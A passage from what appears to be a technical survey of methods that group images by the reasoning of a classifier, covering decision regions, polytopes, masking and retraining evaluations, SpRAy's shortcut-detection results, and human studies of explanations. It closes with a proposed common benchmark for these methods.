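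The boundary is a single hyperplane, so 50 sampled images all give the same one. It separates the two predicted classes exactly, so the region covers every image with the input's predicted label, whatever evidence the network used.

The ranking within the region also becomes much less informative. With only this boundary, the semantic distance between two images is the difference between their score margins. An image's margin is its highest class score minus its second highest. The "most similar" image to a ship recognised by its sail could therefore be a ship recognised by its bow, if both images have the same margin.

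Adding more classes adds boundaries but doesn't remove the difficulty. In a network with four classes, three hyperplanes enclose all the feature maps with a given label and no others. If the sample includes all three hyperplanes, the largest permissible region again covers the whole predicted class.

An analyst could cut the network earlier, so that $G$ contains ReLUs again, but then the choice of layer affects the groups. Suppose, for example, that the cut in the small network comes after its two units instead of before them. The feature map now consists of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-1)$, and the only boundary is where they add up to 1. The region grows to include the image at $(2.5,0)$, even though the network and its predictions haven't changed.

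Methods that group images by contributions still work with a linear final layer, because the terms $w_{ck}v_k$ differ between a ship recognised by its sail and one recognised by its bow.

### Exact coverage as a reply

The region account has an advantage over its rivals because it defines exactly which images an explanation covers. Anyone can check whether a new image is covered by computing which side of each boundary it falls on. If the network gives a covered image a different label, the check reveals an error. Clusters of heat maps or concepts depend on a distance measure chosen by the analyst, and a different measure may give different clusters.

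A region has an advantage over a cluster that comes only as a list of images, because it assigns new images by a fixed rule. The Gaussian mixtures that PCX fits to relevance vectors do this too, but they come from a statistical model with a chosen number of components, while the sides of a region come from the network's own weights. Regions also depend on choices, including the layer, the reference images, the sampled boundaries and the decision to maximise coverage.

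A more basic limitation is that the check concerns only the network's prediction, not the reason for it. Consider the rule "this explanation covers every image that the network labels 'ship'". It specifies exactly which images it covers, applies to new images and always agrees with the network, but it doesn't explain any of the predictions. With two classes and a linear final layer, the region method produces exactly this rule.

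One could combine the two approaches by using a region to select images that reliably get the same label, then grouping those images by what contributed to the label. In the worked run, this would separate the two ships that rely on $a$ from the two that rely on $b$. Grouping reintroduces the need to choose a distance, but only within a set whose coverage is already clear.

### Do linear regions carry meaning?

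Another response is to restore the borders that Lam and colleagues ignore, where units switch on or off without changing the prediction. In the small network, these borders separate the ships that rely on $a$ from those that rely on $b$. But the prediction can still rest on different evidence for two images in the same exact polytope. At $(4, 1.1)$ and $(1.1, 4)$, both units are on and the weights are identical, but $a$ supplies 3 of the first image's score of 3.1 and only 0.1 of the second's.

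Images in one polytope may not share a prediction, as in the coat and pullover example. Chu and colleagues found the same with ankle boots and bags, where one polytope held nearly all the training images and the next two held nine boots and three bags. They compare this to "divide and conquer", in which setting aside a few awkward images makes the rest easier to separate. An image may therefore fall in one of these small polytopes because it is a difficult case, not because it has a particular visual property.

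Groups of neighbouring polytopes may be more meaningful. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) proposes them as the basic elements for describing what a network has learned. The paper gives each polytope a code that records which of the network's units are on. Two adjacent polytopes differ in only one unit, so they usually apply similar weights. Groups of them could therefore be a compromise between exact polytopes and regions that cover a whole class.

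Black and colleagues first clustered activations in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT2-small, a language model. Most clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as one type of animal. Clustering the on-off codes also produced meaningful groups, even though these codes omit how strongly each unit responds. The examples of code clusters come from the language model, so they are only indirect evidence about image classifiers.

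A second test measured the density of polytope borders between pairs of images in InceptionV1. This density is the number of units whose on-off states differ between the two images, divided by the distance between the images' activations. It was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network did not show this pattern.

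Other results were less favourable. When Black and colleagues scaled an image's activations up or down, many of the changes in its label happened where borders were sparse. They had expected the label to change where borders were dense. They also found directions that kept the same meaning across the polytopes of a layer, which supports methods that extract concepts as directions. They are unsure whether the benefits of studying polytopes justify the added complexity.

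Earlier work had shown that on-off codes contain a lot of information about an image's class. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) recorded the codes of the last hidden layer and classified each test image by the training images with the most similar codes. On 10,000 handwritten digits, this method made 158 errors using codes from a ReLU network, while the network itself made 161. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the error rate was 43.63% with codes and 34.49% for the network, which used a related type of unit called maxout.

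These studies show that the regions a network creates are related to its classes. But this is weak evidence for shared reasons, because images of one class would probably have similar codes even if the network recognised them in two or three ways. A better test would compare the codes of images with the same label but known differences in evidence, such as horses with and without a source tag.

Much of the other research on linear regions concerns their number and shape. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes each region by its volume, elongation and number of boundaries. An exception is *TropEx* (Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021), which examines the information in the regions' linear coefficients and finds that convolutional and fully connected networks use their regions differently. Whether two images share a region can also depend on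 the definition of a linear region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) identifies six common definitions and finds that the choice of definition led to inconsistencies in some earlier work.

### Smooth activations and attention

Exact polytopes exist only if the network is piecewise linear. Chu and colleagues left smooth activation functions to future work, and Lam and colleagues consider only piecewise linear ones. Vision transformers usually have smooth activation functions, and their attention is not piecewise linear either.

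Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, show what replaces a region when the activation function is smooth. A ReLU with input $z$ chooses between two linear functions, 0 and $z$, and outputs the larger. The soft version gives each function a probability and outputs the weighted average:

$$p_{\text{on}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{output} = p_{\text{on}}\, z.$$

In a soft version of the small network, the image at $(4,0)$ would have its first unit 95% on and its second 27% on. At $(5,0)$, the first unit would be 98% on. Each image has its own mixture, so the two no longer share exactly the same weights, although they did with ReLUs. The probabilities also indicate how close an image is to the border, which a hard on-off state doesn't record. An analyst could group images with similar probabilities, but would again have to decide how similar they must be.

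Lam and colleagues' algorithm could still run on such a network, because the formula needs only the gradient of the score difference and the search checks each region against the network's predictions. But the hyperplanes would be local approximations instead of pieces of the decision boundary, so we could no longer say that a region comes directly from the network.

Attention creates a further difficulty because its output is generally not linear in any region. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and repeatedly updates its representation of each patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches. To get the weights, it compares a list of numbers for that patch, called a query, with a list for every patch, called a key, and passes the resulting scores through softmax. The output is nonlinear because these weights change smoothly with the image and multiply values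 that also depend on the image.

In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) recover flat-sided cells by studying a limiting case in which attention selects only the key with the highest score. If the keys are fixed, all queries that select the same key form one cell. Ordinary softmax gives that key the most weight, and its output gets exponentially closer to the limiting case as a query moves away from the cell's borders. A temperature setting controls how sharply softmax favours the highest score. With scores of 3 and 1, for example, softmax gives the first key 88% of the weight, and dividing the temperature by ten gives it almost all of the weight.

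These cells don't yet provide groups of images, because each photograph produces its own keys and a cell defined for one photograph generally doesn't apply to another. There can also be an enormous number of cells. Su and Liu prove that the maximum grows as a power of the number of patches, and that power is 144 for a sufficiently wide transformer with 12 attention heads and 12 layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) also shows that softmax attention can approximate the hard version as closely as desired, but the result covers networks constructed for a proof, not trained ones.

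Another adaptation keeps the linear formula without the regions. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes a language model's attention weights, normalisation and activation functions at the values they take for one input. This gives a linear map that reproduces the model's output for that input almost exactly. Each input needs its own map, so each explanation covers only one input.

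## How to check that a discovered logic is real

A method can return a coherent group of images and a plausible description even if the network reached its predictions for them in different ways. Researchers check the result in five main ways. Each involves changing the image, the network or the information given to people, and seeing whether the outcome fits the supposed logic.

| Test | What the tester does | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
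|---|---|---|---|
| Masking pixels | Blacks out part of an image and runs the network again | The visible part keeps the score high, or hiding a part lowers it | Whether the black area itself affected the score |
| Deleting units | Sets some internal units to zero | The network needs those units | What the units respond to |
| Editing a feature | Adds or removes one suspected feature | The feature affects the prediction | Features nobody suspected |
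| Planting a shortcut | Trains a network on data with a known false clue | The method can find that clue | Whether it can find subtler, natural ones |
| Asking people | Gives people explanations and a task | The explanations help with that task | Whether the explanations are correct |

### Why masking is weak evidence

Masking is quick and popular, and Lam and colleagues' main results, the Average Drop scores, depend on it. Their test leaves 80% of each picture black. Training included no pictures like these, so the network's score reflects both the missing information and how unusual the picture is.

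*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) separated the effect of removing information from the effect of making pictures unfamiliar to the network. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a uniform colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures classified only 0.5% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 76.68% of intact ones. But a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way got 63.53% right. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the altered pictures being unlike those it was trained on.

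Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the pixels that a heat map ranks highest from all training and test images, training new networks on the altered images, and measuring how far accuracy falls. Three basic kinds of heat map, none of them Grad-CAM or LRP, did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

Retraining tests a different network from the one that produced the heat maps, a drawback that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a hospital's marker. If the marker is removed from every X-ray, a new network may learn to use the lungs instead, and its accuracy might hardly fall even though the original network relied on the marker. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how the new network can also learn the class from the mask, since a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird. One remedy is to fill the hole with a noisy blend of the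 surrounding pixels.

Black areas also push predictions towards particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches of ImageNet pictures and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". They then blacked out the areas that LIME had marked as important. Blacking out randomly chosen areas changed the network's predictions about as quickly, so the test couldn't show that LIME's choices were better than random ones. The test worked better with a vision transformer, which can leave out patches altogether, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels.

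In a network with two classes, this bias can make a poor explanation look good. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant areas changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. If black areas favour "healthy" in general, a masked scan of a healthy brain could keep a high "healthy" score whichever part remained visible.

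Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network. If $z$ is the list of class scores for a masked image, they replace it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

and choose $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on masked images match the network's predictions on the whole images. This improved the explanations from LIME and a similar method, SHAP, on brain scans. But they mask patches at random, and some masks must cover the tumour. The correction is then fitted to restore a label whose evidence is gone, so it could hide a real loss of information.

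Some masking scores are also easy to game. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) introduced a fake heat map that marks every pixel except the one in the top left corner. This map explains nothing, but it gets almost perfect Average Drop and Average Increase scores because the masked picture is nearly identical to the original. Researchers have since combined Average Drop with measures that penalise such maps, but *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) shows that naive maps can still do well on two of the three components at once.

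This trick doesn't work on Lam and colleagues' test, because every heat map keeps the same share of pixels, 20%. That makes the comparison fairer than one that lets the marked area vary. But the test scores each image separately, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that the classifier used the same reason for all the images.

### Deleting units and editing features

Setting units to zero, as Meynen and colleagues did, tests the network's internal computation more directly, but the later layers may then receive a combination of values that no real image produces. For a claim about one group, a more useful test would be to switch off the units linked to that group and check that other images with the same label keep their predictions.

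Editing the suspected feature usually gives stronger evidence, because the picture can stay realistic and the result concerns something a person can name. For example, adding a source tag to a picture of a sports car made a classifier label it a "horse". To test a group, the researcher should make the same edit to images outside it. If removing a sail changes the label of most ships in the group and few outside it, the group probably reflects a real difference in how the network recognises ships.

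Klotz and colleagues score concepts similarly, using their edited pairs of images. They record whether the concept is on (1) or off (0) in each image and subtract the first value from the second, so a concept for spots should score +1 when an edit adds spots.

Editing usually requires somebody to suspect a feature first. Software can help by making small changes to a picture until the prediction changes. In an example from Delzer and Bender, a network had learned that smiling people tended to have a bold watermark in the corner of their photographs. The software turned "not smiling" into "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, without changing the mouth. Such software has to keep the picture realistic, because tiny, meaningless changes to the pixels can also change a prediction. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) instead uses an AI agent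 to propose features that a classifier might rely on, such as a dog's white fur, and run experiments to test them.

### Planting a shortcut

With natural images, nobody knows all the reasons behind a network's predictions. Researchers can get round this by adding a false clue to the training data and checking that the network learned it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a score for this check. If the clue goes with class $j$, the score is

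$$P(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the clue} \mid \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without it}).$$

They count a network as relying on the clue if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every clue and class.

One study tested explanation methods on X-rays and photographs of dogs, using three clues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Heat maps and TCAV could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. Heat maps also gave false alarms by marking a clue that the network didn't use. When the tester didn't know the clue and had only images without it, none of the methods reliably revealed that the network used it.

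Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about whether a network relies on a clue, but people often can't see it. For each clue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from, and tested this classifier on explanations from new networks. When the clue was a small square in the corner of simple artificial images, the classifier was right 79.9% of the time with heat maps and 71.5% with concepts, compared with 50% for guessing.

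This result gives some reason to analyse explanations by computer instead of by eye. But the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it had to detect, and nobody has such examples for an unknown shortcut.

### Testing SpRAy on known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could find the groups without such training. Many methods for correcting a network need to know which images contain the shortcut, and researchers often assume that these labels exist. Delzer and Bender replaced them with SpRAy's groups. They used five datasets, each with two classes:

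- Squares: the task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: the task is to recognise smiling faces, and the shortcut is how bold a watermark is.
- CelebA Blond: the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17: the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue samples, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
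- Follicles: the task is to tell at what stage of development an ovarian follicle is, and the shortcut is its size.

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the shortcut, such as a dark background, and 98% of the other class has the opposite value. With 800 training images, this leaves two rare groups of 8 images each. In the asymmetric version, one class is split 98 to 2 and the other evenly, which leaves one rare group of 8. Follicles kept its natural proportions, and its smallest group had 93 training images.

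The ResNet-18 networks learned the shortcuts, some almost completely. On symmetric Squares, the network classified every training image correctly, but its test accuracy averaged only 51.1% across the four groups and was 1.8% in the worst group.

The next table shows the percentage of images in each SpRAy group that belonged there. A and B are the two classes, and 0 and 1 are the two values of the shortcut. A dash means Delzer and Bender couldn't get usable groups.

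| Dataset | A, 0 | A, 1 | B, 0 | B, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0 | 100.0 (rare) | 81.8 (rare) | 99.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 (rare) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 99.1 | 20.0 (rare) | 58.3 (rare) | 99.4 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | – | – | – | – |
| Blond, both versions | – | – | – | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | – | – | 72.7 (rare) | 99.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 71.3 | 64.5 | 99.8 | 81.8 (rare) |
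| Follicles | 87.3 | 76.1 | 63.4 | 96.5 |

The high figures for the large groups mean little, because when a class is divided 98 to 2, a group containing the whole class would be 98% correct. The rare groups are more informative. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy's worst group contained 30 images, including only 6 of the 10 in the training and validation data that belonged there. Imbalance doesn't explain all the errors. In asymmetric Camelyon17, class A was evenly divided, yet its two groups were only 71.3% and 64.5% correct.

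To get even these results, Delzer and Bender plotted the images as points on a plane and mostly drew the groups by hand, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They also tried different layers and settings, and they knew what the shortcut was. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been real discoveries. In Camelyon17, it grouped some images by a black bar that occurred in only one class. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. The networks may have used these features too, but there were no labels to check this. The existing labels also record only whether an image contains the shortcut, not whether the network relied on it for that image.

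Delzer and Bender then used the groups to correct the networks. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups it handles worst. P-ClArC removes the direction that represents the shortcut from the network's activations, and RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction. The table gives average accuracy over the four groups, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's.

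| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
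| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

Correction with SpRAy's labels gave lower accuracy than correction with the true labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons and higher accuracy in five. On average, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower with SpRAy's labels. They still improved the network in every case except RR-ClArC on Follicles, although sometimes only slightly.

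SpRAy accounts for only part of the loss. On asymmetric Squares, its groups were at least 98.4% correct, but P-ClArC's accuracy still fell from 85.2% to 76.2%. Delzer and Bender chose each method's settings by its accuracy on validation images, and outside Follicles each rare group had only two such images. One lucky prediction could therefore lead them to choose a poor version of the network.

A fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It generates edited images and has a teacher label them. It had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine settings, even when the other methods had the true labels. But this was not an independent test, because Delzer and Bender helped write *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which promotes CFKD. CFKD also had information that the other methods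 didn't have, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the shortcut.

These results support Delzer and Bender's conclusion that SpRAy struggles with complex features and severe imbalance, at least for small datasets and ResNet-18. But the study did not test decision regions, extracted concepts or PCX, so it can't show whether any of them would have found the groups more accurately.

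### The retina test

Lam and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people judge retinal scans. They gave 20 people who knew nothing about retinal disease a ten-minute written tutorial, then asked each of them to classify 50 scans as normal or as showing a disease called DME. A "definite" answer earned 2 points if right and lost 2 if wrong, a "maybe" answer earned or lost 1, and "not sure" scored 0.

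In the first round, participants saw the network's prediction for each scan. The network was about 97% accurate, but Lam and colleagues told participants it was only 80% accurate, to simulate people who distrust a model. In the second round, participants judged the same 50 scans in a new order. This time they could choose to see similar scans and heat maps and to enlarge the pictures. Those who used these options more often tended to improve more between the rounds.

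This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the improvement. Everyone did the round with explanations second, on scans they had already studied, so practice or familiarity with the scans could have helped. No control group repeated the test without explanations. Participants also chose how often to use the explanations, and those who used them most may have been more motivated.

Another difficulty is that participants could raise their scores just by trusting the network more, whether or not the explanations were accurate. Changing "maybe" to "definite" on every correct answer would gain points without changing any diagnosis. A participant who always answered "definite" in agreement with a network that was right 97% of the time would score about 94 out of 100.

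A better test would randomly assign people to see explanations or not, use new scans, and include cases the network gets wrong. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby et al., 2025) uses a design of this kind with lay people. Its eight groups each pair an accurate or an inaccurate model with one of four levels of explanation, including none.

### Do explanations help people find shortcuts?

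Adebayo and colleagues ran an early controlled study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated whether they would recommend using the classifier. Some had been warned that it might rely on a false clue. None of the explanations helped participants who hadn't been warned. Among those who had, only TCAV helped, and only when the false clue was visible.

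The studies in which CRP and CRAFT helped people spot a bias used different tasks, which may explain their apparent conflict with these results. Participants in the CRP study were asked about one particular black border, which is much easier than finding an unknown shortcut, and CRAFT's participants had to predict the classifier's output.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes experiments in which people learn to predict a classifier's decisions. One group received explanations with no useful information, to test whether merely having an explanation makes people pay more attention. This group predicted the decisions less accurately than people who received no explanation. A method that puts images in the wrong group could therefore be worse than no method.

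People may also overlook a shortcut when the evidence is in front of them. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people pictures of someone near a railway track, together with an AI's judgement of whether the situation was dangerous. As an explanation, participants also saw five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI seemed to be relying on the background, which was irrelevant. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

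| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| The person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The difference for the background was not statistically significant, so on average participants didn't rate the AI lower for relying on the background. Only five of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, even though the instructions had warned that pictures could be too similar. When the person's distance from the track varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

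This matters for any method that presents its result as a group of similar images, such as SpRAy or Lam and colleagues' method. However, the study used a simulated AI and novice participants. The participants may also have been judging whether the background was relevant to danger, without thinking about what the AI had used.

A rise in trust is a poor substitute for these tests. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that the better people understood explanations of biased models, the less they trusted the models. Asking people whether an explanation seems to fit is also a poor substitute. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 online participants judged how well pictures generated as explanations matched what a classifier had focused on. Their judgments show whether the pictures look plausible, but not whether people can use them to predict what the classifier will do. *Keeping Parts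 Honest* (2026) describes a more demanding task, in which people choose a bird's true species from four explanations. It reports results separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong, so people can't do well on both just by following the model.

### A test for all four accounts

A common test could use artificial pictures in which a sail, a bow or a small tag in the corner is enough to identify a ship. For example, 60% of the ships could have only the sail, 35% only the bow and 5% only the tag. The sail and bow would vary in position, while the tag would always be in the same corner. Water would appear in half of the pictures with ships and half of those without, so it wouldn't help identify a ship.

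After training a network on these pictures, the researchers would test what it relies on for each image. They would replace the sail, bow or tag with plausible background and see whether the predicted label changes, then replace an equally large patch of water as a control. The results would show what the network relied on, which the labels in Delzer and Bender's study did not. Images whose predicted label doesn't change after any edit would go into a separate category, since the network might be using a feature the researchers did not plan.

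SpRAy, PCX, Lam and colleagues' method, and a concept method such as CRAFT would then receive the same network and the same unlabelled images. The researchers would fix all settings in advance on another dataset, so that nobody could adjust them to fit the answer. For each input image, every method would return the group it assigns that image to. The researchers would then measure what share of the group was classified for the same reason as the input, and what share of all images classified for that reason the group includes.

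The first figure should be averaged over the three reasons, not over all images. A method that returned every ship would get 60% for a sail image, 35% for a bow image and 5% for a tag image, which averages to 33% over the three reasons even though the method has found nothing. Groups of nearest neighbours in feature space and groups from an untrained network would be further baselines.

The descriptions need a separate test. Someone who doesn't know about the sail, bow and tag would look at each method's output and propose one edit that should change the group's labels. The researchers would make that edit to ships inside and outside the group. The description's score would be the percentage of labels changed inside the group minus the percentage changed outside, so 90% and 10% would give 80 points. The test works equally well for regions, heat maps, concepts and units, because it measures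 only what a person can learn from them.

The researchers would repeat the analysis with new random samples and starting values, and compare which images were grouped together. They would also train a second network on images without tags, to see which methods find a tag shortcut that the network never learned. Using both a VGG and a ResNet would show how much decision regions depend on having hidden layers after the last convolution.

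Finally, people would predict the network's labels for newly edited ships. Each person would be randomly assigned an explanation from one of the methods, an explanation of the wrong group, or no explanation.
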